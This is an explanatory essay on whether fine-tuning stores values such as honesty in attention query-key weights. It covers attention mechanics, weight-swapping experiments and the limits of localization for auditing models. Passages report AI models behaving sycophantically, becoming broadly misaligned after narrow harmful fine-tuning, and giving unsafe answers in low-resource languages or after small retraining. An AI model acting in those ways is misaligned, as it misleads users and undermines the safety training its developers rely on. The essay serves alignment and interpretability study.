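# Does fine-tuning store values in a language model's attention weights?

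## Attention heads, fine-tuning and the claim about values

Large language models acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text. Developers then fine-tune them, which means training them for a shorter time on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can make a model refuse harmful requests, flatter its user or give harmful advice. One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning stores high-level values, such as honesty or harmlessness, in the query and key weights of the model's attention heads. These weights are learned numbers that determine which earlier words the model draws on while it processes the current one.

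The claim matters in practice because, if values sat in identifiable weights, an auditor could inspect them directly instead of inferring them from answers to thousands of prompts. The auditor could also compare two checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training) to see whether a value had shifted. A developer could freeze those weights before giving the model to a customer for further training. If values are instead spread over the whole network, or depend on how its parts interact on a given prompt, an auditor could inspect the query and key weights and find nothing wrong even though the model's behaviour had changed.

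The word "value" has two meanings in this field. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and named three of its vectors "query", "key" and "value". This kind of value is a list of numbers that carries content from one token to another, and is unrelated to ethics. From here on, "value" means only an evaluative priority such as honesty, and the technical object is called a V vector.

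### One attention head, step by step

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use the term "residual stream" for the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. The stream is a shared channel that carries each layer's output to later layers and does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in the largest.

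Each layer has an attention part and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token position on its own. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Programmers usually write a layer's heads as one large matrix operation, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is mathematically the same as each head computing its own output and adding it to the stream separately. Researchers can therefore remove or replace one head without changing the other heads in that layer.

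A head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. It does the following, where $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$:

1. It projects the stream into three shorter vectors: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the current position, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a V vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ at every position $j$ up to and including the current one.
2. It computes a score for each of those positions, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors.
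3. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, using the softmax function: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$.
4. It averages the V vectors with those weights, multiplies the result by $W_O$, and adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

Vaswani and colleagues stack the vectors of all positions into matrices and write steps 2 to 4, up to the multiplication by $W_O$, in one line:

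$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores. Large scores push the softmax towards putting all its weight on one token, where the gradients used in training almost vanish. A mask also sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of zero, so the model cannot use the text it is being trained to predict.

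As an example, suppose a prompt ends in the tokens "poison" and "?", and the residual stream has only three dimensions, which stand for "dangerous topic", "end of a question" and "refuse". After the earlier layers, the residual stream is $(2, 0, 0)$ at "poison" and $(0, 1, 0)$ at "?". The head's query, key and V vectors have one component each, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 1$. Its $W_Q$ reads the second dimension, its $W_K$ and $W_V$ both read the first, and its $W_O$ writes to the third.

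At "?" the query is 1. The keys are 2 for "poison" and 0 for "?", so the scores are 2 and 0. The softmax gives "poison" a weight of $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$ and "?" a weight of 0.12. The V vectors are 2 and 0, so their weighted sum is $0.88 \times 2 + 0.12 \times 0 = 1.76$. The head writes 1.76 into the "refuse" dimension, and the stream at "?" becomes $(0, 1, 1.76)$. Later layers can use the 1.76 to raise the probability of words that open a refusal.

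Real models are much harder to read than this. The dimensions of a residual stream have no labels, and individual dimensions need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. Reading a value off the weights therefore requires a way to find the directions that carry meaning, and the raw matrix entries do not provide one.

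### Where to look and what to write

In the formulas above, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the output only through their product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, which is used to compute the score. Similarly, $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect the output only through $W_O W_V$. Researchers therefore refer to QK weights and OV weights. The QK weights determine which positions a head attends to, given the contents of the residual stream, and the OV weights determine what the head adds to the residual stream from those positions. In the example, $W_{QK}$ is a three-by-three matrix with a single non-zero entry, which links "end of a question" on the query side to "dangerous topic" on the key side.

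Attention scores depend on the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so comparing only one of these matrices across checkpoints can mislead. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ leaves every score and the model's behavior unchanged, but a comparison of the query matrices alone would show a large change. Fine-tuning only $W_Q$ also changes what the unchanged $W_K$ contributes to the score.

The claim about values concerns the QK weights, so it is much narrower than the claim that attention heads matter for a model's values. A head could be essential to refusal solely because of what its OV weights add to the residual stream.

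Some evidence suggests that the rule for which positions a head attends to could involve something as abstract as a value. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied why heads attend where they do in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, which are directions they had labelled by the kind of text that activates them. Because the attention score is linear in the query side and in the key side, it splits into a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature.

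In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the heads that picked out the option responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens around 1945. They responded more strongly where the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The team tested this mechanism by steering, or turning features up or down by hand. They suppressed "correct answer" on the right option and injected it into a wrong one. If QK weights can pick out correct answers, they could presumably pick out dangerous requests or dishonest statements too.

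An attention head can find a "correct answer" feature only if that feature is already present on a token. In the same case, Kamath and colleagues traced the feature back to others about 1945 and the end of the war, so the QK weights were responding to a result already computed elsewhere in the network. Harmfulness could work the same way. The QK weights might make the model check for harm before answering, while everything it has learned about what counts as harm is stored in other components. Whether that counts as a value stored in the QK weights is partly a matter of definition, but it matters to an auditor who plans to inspect only those weights.

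In very small models, researchers can read QK weights directly. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies single-layer attention models trained to predict a number from example pairs in the prompt. The weights started out random, but during training the block of the key-query matrix that handles the inputs became diagonal, so the score measured how similar a new input was to each earlier one. When the inputs were correlated, the QK weights took on the covariance structure of the data. So these weights can store something general about what a model was trained on. But the layer in these models acts on the raw input, whereas a head halfway up a language model acts on the output of many earlier layers, and linear regression is very different from a value such as honesty.

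Two features of current architectures complicate experiments on query and key weights. Rotary position encoding, which is commonly used, rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention score reflects the distance between tokens as well as their content. Many models also have groups of heads that share one key matrix and one value matrix (key-value groups), so an experimenter cannot replace one head's key weights without also changing those of the other heads in its group.

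### Weights, attention patterns and the KV cache

An attention head's weights stay fixed once training ends, but the head computes a new attention pattern, the set of numbers $A_{ij}$, for each prompt. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment that relies on this difference. An experimenter runs a model once and records its attention patterns, then runs it again using the recorded patterns in place of the ones it would compute. The experimenter could also take the patterns from a different checkpoint.

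A head's attention pattern can change while its QK weights stay the same. Readers can easily check this with the example of "poison" and "?".

| What changes | Attention to "poison" | Amount written to "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| $W_Q$ doubles | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| $W_O$ doubles | 0.88 | 3.52 |
| An earlier layer writes $(0, 2, 0)$ at "?" in place of $(0, 1, 0)$ | 0.98 | 1.96 |

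Doubling the query weights has the same effect on this prompt as changing an earlier layer, so someone who saw only the attention pattern and the head's output couldn't tell which had changed. The problem gets worse with depth, because a late head's queries and keys depend on everything that earlier heads and MLPs have written to the residual stream. A change in attention after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the QK weights changed. The QK weights can also change with little effect on attention, because a change to $W_{QK}$ along directions that rarely occur in the residual stream will barely alter any attention pattern.

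The KV cache is also specific to one prompt. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and V vectors of all the tokens before it. Software stores these in a cache so that the model does not recompute them at every step. It does not store queries, because a token's query is used only at that token's position.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had a fine-tuned model process the prompt, then gave its cache to the base model (the model before the fine-tuning under study), which wrote the answer. If the base model shows the fine-tuned behaviour, the altered processing of the prompt was sufficient to produce it. They also gave the base model's cache to the fine-tuned model, to test whether the fine-tuned model needs its own. This method separates the processing of the prompt from the writing of the answer. It cannot isolate the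 effect of the key weights, because the cache holds V vectors as well as keys and every layer below affects both.

### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) studies the update $\Delta W$, as do several earlier attempts to find traces of alignment in the weights. An ordinary fine-tuning run updates the query, key, value, output and MLP matrices together, so we can infer little about what a change in the query and key weights does just from seeing that they changed.

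Developers of open models commonly fine-tune in three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the responses in a set of prompt-response pairs.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own answers and rewards those that pass an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known solution of a mathematics problem.

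The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), whose recipe other developers have since adopted. The stages differ greatly in size and content. For OLMo 2, an open model family, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gives 939,000 samples for SFT, 378,000 for DPO and 29,900 for RLVR. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) follows the Tülu recipe with about 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 10,000 prompts for RLVR, most of them mathematics questions. One would expect values to enter mainly through the model responses in SFT and the preferences in DPO, and much less through mathematics questions with known answers.

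Testing that expectation requires the checkpoints between the stages, which developers often don't release. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the checkpoint from the end of every stage of *Olmo 3*, along with the training data, and the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families also have public intermediate checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints have the same architecture, so a researcher can copy one head's weights from the DPO checkpoint into the RLVR checkpoint and measure the behaviour again.

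Many experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes $W$ and learns an addition of the form $\Delta W = BA$, up to a constant factor, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank $r$ of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would train. Removing the addition restores the base model exactly.

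LoRA is also convenient for testing the claim, because the experimenter chooses which matrices receive an addition and could limit training to $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Most researchers have no reason to do so. Loos and Eberle, for example, used rank 32 on all linear modules, so every type of weight could change.

### Who comes near to the claim

Nobody appears to have published the full claim that fine-tuning stores high-level values in the QK weights. Several recent works use similar terms but measure different things.

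Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closest to the claim's wording in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, which reports "value heads" for honesty, harmlessness and four other qualities. They found these heads by training classifiers on head activations, and suppressed a head by shrinking its V vectors without changing its attention pattern. They consider the specialization intrinsic to language models, which is nearly the opposite of saying that fine-tuning put it there. Chaudhury (2025) does compare a base model with its tuned counterpart in *Alignment Is Localized*, but the title refers to localization in the activations of whole layers, not in heads or their weights.

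Emergent misalignment is the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traces it at the level of attention heads by substituting the outputs of fine-tuned heads into the base model's computation. A head's output depends on its QK weights, its OV weights and its input, so the substitution does not show which of these fine-tuning changed. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) treats QK and OV weights separately. It reports that instruction tuning makes the gradients on the query and key weights denser and more consistent, but these gradients are training signals, and nobody has linked them to any particular value.

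Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, come nearest to a direct test. They copied query and output weights from base models into the matching heads of aligned models, and they swapped attention patterns between successive training stages. They measured a simple form of sycophancy, in which the model abandons a correct answer to a multiple-choice question after a hint towards a wrong one. This behaviour is quite different from a value, and copying query and output weights replaces only one matrix in each of the QK and OV pairs. Their conclusion is also evidence against the claim. They hold that the relevant heads exist before alignment begins, and that post-training seems to change when and how strongly a model uses them.

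## What would make the claim true or false

An experiment can test the claim that fine-tuning stores values in the query-key (QK) weights only if "value" and "stored" are defined precisely enough for the results to contradict it. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison might have a general aversion to harm, or it might have learned to apologise whenever certain words appear. If damaging some weights stops the refusals, that might be only because the model can no longer write sensible text.

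### When a behaviour counts as a value

Many studies of language models borrow their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In his account, Schwartz (2022) holds that values transcend specific actions and situations, which separates them from norms and attitudes, and that they guide selection. The questionnaire notes of the European Social Survey (2023) give honesty as an example, since it can matter at work, in school, in sport and in politics. Schwartz also ties values to feelings, but an experiment on weights can do without that part. For a language model, a value commitment is a value that passes three tests of behaviour:

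- Generality: it shapes the model's behaviour across topics, phrasings, languages and formats, including ones absent from the fine-tuning data.
- Causal effect on choices: changing it changes what the model does when the value conflicts with something else, and not only how the model describes itself.
- Stability under pressure: it persists when a user objects, raises the stakes or rewords a request to get around it.

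Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, measured something close to generality. They asked several models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared the answers across paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages. The models were fairly consistent, though more so on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. Base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones, which counts against the view that fine-tuning puts the values in. But consistency alone is weak evidence of values, because a model that chose a bland middle position on every question would be consistent without valuing anything.

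Questionnaires are also a poor guide to what a model does. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, gave models personal dilemmas and asked which of Schwartz's ten values the advice should encourage or discourage. The models then wrote the advice, and another model labelled the values in it. For GPT-4o, the match between the stated values and the labelled ones was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random labels scored 0.30. Having the models reason in writing first lowered the match for three of the four. Some of the mismatch may come from the labelling, which agreed only moderately well with human annotators, but *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) also reports substantial gaps between stated values and actions in six models. Even a perfect match would only show a correlation. To show that a value affects a model's choices, an experimenter has to change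 the value and see whether the choices change.

Stability is harder to judge because instructions can change the values a model expresses. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas that set one of Schwartz's values against another, such as a plan for mass surveillance to prevent terrorism. They asked ten models to argue for one side, the other, or neither. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value's score rose when the model argued for it and fell when the model argued against it.

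This does not show that nothing is stable, since a lawyer can argue a client's case without giving up her own opinions. The same team's other manipulations are more informative. When they forced a binary choice with high stakes and little time, the models gave less priority to pleasure and more to security and goals. When they framed values negatively, some values changed less than others. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and a study that reports stable values should state which kind of pressure it applied.

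Researchers disagree about whether any model has commitments of this kind. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a model's preference as a probability distribution that shifts with the context and the model's reasoning. The storage claim could be true either way, since weights could store either one fixed preference or a rule that turns contexts into preferences. It would be false if the preferences followed no such rule.

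### How the usual stand-ins measure up

Experiments on model internals need a behaviour that a program can score thousands of times, so they rarely measure a value commitment directly. They use four main stand-ins, none of which clearly passes all three tests.

| Stand-in behaviour | Generality | Effect on choices | Stability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Many harmful topics, but one kind of response | Strong, since it decides whether the model helps | Weak | Partial |
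| Reduced toxicity | Mostly a matter of wording | Slight | Weak | Poor |
| Sycophancy | Any topic on which the user has a view | Strong, since it can change the answer | It consists of giving way to pressure | Partial, as a sign that honesty is missing |
| Emergent misalignment | Broad by definition | Strong, since it changes the advice | Open | Closest |

Refusal and reduced toxicity are not very stable. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work in which aligned models gave unsafe answers to prompts in languages with little training data, and in which a small amount of retraining brought back unwanted tendencies. It also cites Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained to be non-toxic kept their internal representations of toxicity but no longer activated them. Such a model has learned to avoid certain outputs, which is much weaker than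 a commitment to harmlessness.

Refusal is also a weak measure because its rate changes with many different values. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to induce 15 values, one at a time, in eight open models. They fine-tuned each model on preference pairs that expressed the value and also requested the value in a system prompt. They then gave the models harmful instructions. Inducing empathy, honesty or legality made refusals more common. Inducing violence or deception made them less common, and inducing creativity reduced them even more. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a change in the refusal rate which value has changed, or whether any has.

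Sycophancy has a similar problem. All 15 values made the models' language more validating, including values not obviously related to pleasing the user. Validating someone's feelings also differs from abandoning a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one, so a study of one provides little evidence about the other.

Emergent misalignment comes closest to a value commitment because it is so broad, but it could still be a general loss of restraint. It would count as a commitment to causing harm only if it persisted when the model could do better at its task by being helpful, or when the user objected.

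### What "stored in" would require

A behaviour that comes from fine-tuning is stored in a set of weights if four conditions hold:

1. Fine-tuning changed those weights.
2. Restoring the old weights in the fine-tuned model removes the behaviour.
3. Copying the new weights into the base model produces the behaviour.
4. Both operations leave the model's other behaviour intact.

The condition that the weights changed is needed because a model can express a value much more often without any such change. In one of Arora and colleagues' tests, Mistral-Instruct expressed the target value in 2.8% of its answers. Fine-tuning alone raised this to 4.5%, while the system prompt alone raised it to 42.9%. The larger increase came from text that the researchers could delete without changing the weights.

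Removing and producing a behaviour are separate conditions because weights can depend on one another. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) likewise treats removal and recovery as distinct requirements. Let $b(q, r)$ be the refusal rate of a model whose QK weights are old ($q=0$) or new ($q=1$) and whose remaining weights are old ($r=0$) or new ($r=1$). Suppose an experimenter measures these rates:

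| | Old remaining weights | New remaining weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old QK weights | 10% | 20% |
| New QK weights | 15% | 90% |

Restoring the old QK weights in the fine-tuned model lowers refusals by 70 percentage points, from 90% to 20%. Copying the new ones into the base model raises refusals by only 5 points, from 10% to 15%. The 65-point difference between these effects is the interaction, $b(1,1) - b(0,1) - b(1,0) + b(0,0)$. An experimenter who only restored weights would conclude that refusal is stored in the QK weights, even though it also needs a change elsewhere in the model. Conversely, if two sets of weights can each produce the behaviour alone, restoring only one of them will seem to have no effect.

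A model that stops refusing requests after some of its weights are changed may just be damaged, since a model that can no longer write a sentence will also stop refusing. Experimenters can rule this out by checking that the model's other behaviour is intact, using unrelated tests. They can also change random sets of weights of the same size to see whether the effect depends on which weights they chose. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, switching off eight selected attention heads lowered accuracy on a task about weighing reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for matched random sets.

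Nobody knows in advance which weights, if any, store a model's values, so nobody can check whether a method finds the right ones. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a case with a known answer, using facts instead of values. They continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. They assigned each group a different random 5% of the eligible weights, and training on texts about people in that group updated only those weights. They could then test whether methods for making a model forget particular facts alter the weights that hold those facts.

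The methods mostly missed the storage weights. Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it had changed a randomly chosen storage weight more than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is no better than chance. (Some versions of the score also used the direction of the change.) For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given the locations of the storage weights, which scored 0.915. So an intervention can remove a behaviour from a model's output while largely missing the weights that store it.

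The difference appeared when the team trained the models further on other people's details. The models edited with knowledge of the storage weights then reproduced the forgotten email addresses least often, though for some other kinds of detail the two methods held up equally well. Scattering each fact over random individual weights makes it unusually hard to find. A claim about all of a model's QK weights is much coarser and should be easier to check.

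### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

Many studies locate a behaviour in one part of a model, then edit that part to confirm the location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a successful edit is evidence that the location is right. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model they studied assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies activations from the run without noise into the noisy run, a few layers at a time, and records how much of the probability returns. The layers that restore the most appear to carry the fact.

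Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, can reproduce. They compared the tracing results for each fact with the success of ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing one MLP matrix. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success across facts and layers, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

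ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing may have had little left to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. They concluded that tracing shows where a model carries information as it processes a prompt, which is a separate question from where an edit can change the output. An edit in one layer may be able to override what several other layers contribute. They caution that they studied only two models and short factual prompts in English.

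Guo and colleagues confirmed these doubts for methods that, like causal tracing, rank components by their effect on the output. Editing only the components chosen this way often worked no better than updating the whole model. The researchers had more success when they first worked out the steps a model uses to recall a fact, then edited only the MLP layers that look it up. Those edits held up better when the researchers asked for the fact in a multiple-choice format or retrained the model on some of the original facts. Choosing where to edit can therefore help when the choice is based on what each part does.

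The result closest to the claim about values comes from *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), a study of truthfulness in attention heads. Following an earlier method, Wang and Veitch trained a linear probe on each of the 1,024 heads of a 7-billion-parameter model and chose the 16 heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to the output of those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect. On their own, these results would be good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

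Wang and Veitch then used a preference-training method to find the best possible edit at each location, instead of using the fixed vector. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of fine-tuning across all the heads. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time, and five were enough on their own. None of the five had high probe accuracy.

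Two papers find a gap between locating something in a model and controlling it. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that static localization poorly predicts where an intervention will work, and that the model's response to a small trial intervention predicts this much better. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) trains probes restricted to directions along which an intervention can strongly affect the output. These probes improved median steering performance by 17% to 118% across models, but were 3% less accurate at detecting the concept.

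A successful training run limited to the QK weights would prove little about storage. If an optimizer can produce truthful answers from five of 24 random heads, it can probably produce refusals from the QK weights, whether or not ordinary fine-tuning uses them for that. Copying weights between checkpoints is a stricter test because the experimenter uses the weights as fine-tuning left them, without searching for an edit that works. The test can still mislead when old and new weights fit together badly, so the check on other behaviour is still necessary.

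### Four rival accounts

Suppose fine-tuning has given a model a new behaviour, and some of its attention heads now attend to different tokens. At least four accounts could explain this. The table shows what each predicts if it is the whole explanation.

| Account | Restoring old QK weights in the fine-tuned model | Copying new QK weights into the base model | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
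| New encoding: the new QK weights encode the value | Removes the behaviour | Produces the behaviour | Heads distinguish tokens that the old QK weights could not tell apart |
| Re-weighting: the new QK weights strengthen or weaken existing routes | Returns the behaviour to its old level | Produces the behaviour, if the base model has the route | Turning the base model's attention up or down by hand works as well |
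| Changed inputs: the QK weights are the same but receive different inputs | No effect | No effect | The base model's heads attend in the new way when given the fine-tuned model's residual stream |
| Change elsewhere: the cause is in the OV weights, the MLPs or a shift of the residual stream | No effect | No effect | The behaviour survives when the experimenter forces the old attention patterns on the fine-tuned model |

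Under the new-encoding hypothesis, fine-tuning writes a new distinction into the QK weights, such as the difference between a dangerous request and a harmless one. Under re-weighting, the base model could already make that distinction, and fine-tuning only changed how much it counts. The two hypotheses make nearly the same predictions about copied weights, so successfully copying the weights would not show which is correct. An auditor would have to read the QK weights, which under re-weighting would show roughly how much the distinction counts. Only new encoding fully supports the claim that fine-tuning stores values in attention weights.

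Changed inputs and change elsewhere are also closely related, because the inputs change only if something else does, usually the MLPs or OV weights in earlier layers. They differ in whether the behaviour depends on the new attention patterns. If an MLP marks a request as dangerous and a later head attends to that mark, forcing the old attention patterns on the model should remove the refusal. If the MLP directly raises the probability of a refusal, forcing the old patterns should leave the refusal in place. Real fine-tuning probably mixes all four, so the useful result is how much each contributes.

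Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, provide evidence that fine-tuning changes attention a great deal. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification, and repeatedly measured the causal effect of each connection between weight matrices. These effects changed much more for attention matrices than for MLPs, even on a task where the model was over 85% accurate before fine-tuning. They infer that the components identified as important before fine-tuning are a poor guide to which ones will matter afterwards.

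Their result does not support new encoding over the other explanations, though. They group the query, key, V and output matrices together, and the effect of a connection depends on its inputs as well as its weights. The tasks also have little to do with values.

### Splitting a changed attention score

Changed weights and changed inputs both alter attention scores, and a little algebra separates their contributions. In this section $A$ stands for the query-key product $W_{QK}$, not for the attention weights $A_{ij}$ of the earlier formulas. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score before fine-tuning is $s_{ij} = x_i^T A x_j$. Fine-tuning changes the product to $A' = A + D$ and the inputs to $x'_i$ and $x'_j$. The new score is $x_i'^T (A + D)\, x'_j$, so the change is

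$$s'_{ij} - s_{ij} = \underbrace{x_i'^T D\, x'_j}_{\text{weight term}} + \underbrace{x_i'^T A\, x'_j - x_i^T A\, x_j}_{\text{input term}}$$

The input term is how far the score would have moved if the QK weights had stayed the same. The weight term is the further change caused by the new QK weights, given the new inputs. The weight term should be large in the heads that matter for the behaviour if either new encoding or re-weighting is correct, and zero if the changed-inputs account is correct.

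Consider the case where a head divides attention between two tokens whose key-side inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The query input is $(1,0)$, $A$ is the identity matrix and the scale is 1. The scores are 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into attention of 0.73 and 0.27. If fine-tuning swaps the two rows of $A$, the scores become 0 and 1, and the attention becomes 0.27 and 0.73. The scores and attention change in the same way if $A$ stays the same but an earlier layer changes the query input to $(0,1)$.

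| What changes | Scores | Attention | Weight term | Input term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Rows of $A$ swapped | 0, 1 | 0.27, 0.73 | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |
| Query input becomes $(0,1)$ | 0, 1 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Both | 1, 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

As in the "poison" example, the attention pattern alone cannot show that weights changed. An unchanged pattern also cannot show that they stayed the same, since the two changes in the last row cancel.

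The split also depends on the order of the changes. The formula above changes the inputs first and then the weights. Changing the weights first gives a weight term of $x_i^T D\, x_j$, measured on the old inputs, and an input term of $x_i'^T A'\, x'_j - x_i^T A'\, x_j$, measured with the new weights. The total is the same, but the parts can differ greatly. In the last row of the table, the weight term changes sign, from +1 and −1 to −1 and +1.

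The two orders can give different results because the effect of $D$ depends on the inputs. Suppose fine-tuning changes an early MLP so that it adds a signal for dangerous requests in a new direction of the residual stream, and changes a later head so that it responds to that signal. The weight term is zero on the old inputs, which lack the signal, but may be large on the new ones. Neither order is more correct, so an experimenter should report both.

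Adding the same amount to every score at one position doesn't change the softmax output, so only differences between tokens matter. A weight term of +3 for every token, for example, has no effect. The split also covers only one head at a time. Fine-tuning may have changed a late head's inputs by altering the QK weights of heads in earlier layers, and the whole effect would then appear in the late head's input term. Ruling out the QK weights as the cause therefore requires restoring their original values in every layer at once, as well as head by head.

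## Which weights change, and which need to change

The simplest way to test the claim is to subtract the query and key matrices of one checkpoint from those of the next. This requires only the two checkpoints' weights and no prompts. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, because fine-tuning can alter a matrix heavily without affecting a behaviour, or affect the behaviour through changes too small to stand out. Researchers therefore also freeze some of the weights during fine-tuning and check whether the behaviour still appears.

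### Comparing matrices before and after

Three measures of the difference between a matrix $W$ and its fine-tuned version $W' = W + \Delta W$ are common:

- The norm $\|W\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio $\|\Delta W\| / \|W\|$ gives the relative size of the change.
- The cosine treats both matrices as long lists of numbers and measures the angle between them: $\sum_{ij} W_{ij} W'_{ij} / (\|W\| \|W'\|)$. A cosine of 1 means that they differ at most in overall scale.
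- The singular values come from writing a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one input direction and writes one output direction. They give the sizes of those pieces, so the singular values of $\Delta W$ show whether the change is concentrated in a few directions.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared weights in this way for GPT-2 medium, a small early model with 24 layers. They began by looking for weights that produce toxic text. An MLP layer with input $x$ computes

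$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(a_i \cdot x)\, b_i$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. Each neuron $i$ has an input vector $a_i$, which determines how strongly it fires, and an output vector $b_i$, which it then writes to the residual stream. (Lee and colleagues call these "key" and "value" vectors, but they belong to the MLP and have nothing to do with attention.)

The team trained a linear probe on the last layer to separate toxic comments from others, and it was 94% accurate. They then searched the MLPs for output vectors that point in the probe's direction and found several that promote swear words or insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's residual stream lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit toxic text.

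Next they ran DPO on pairs of continuations, with the non-toxic one preferred. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Yet all the parameters, including those of the attention heads and the toxic output vectors, were essentially unchanged, each with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original.

Lee and colleagues explain the lower toxicity by a shift in the residual stream away from the directions that make the toxic neurons fire. They trace the shift to small changes in the output vectors of many neurons in earlier MLP layers. Most of those vectors moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contribute to it because a GPT-2 neuron that isn't firing has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the sign of what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

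To see how small changes can add up, suppose a neuron's activation is −0.1 and fine-tuning moves its output vector by −0.01 along some direction (both numbers are invented). The neuron then adds a negligible extra 0.001 along that direction. But a layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, and if all of them did the same, they would move the residual stream by about 4.

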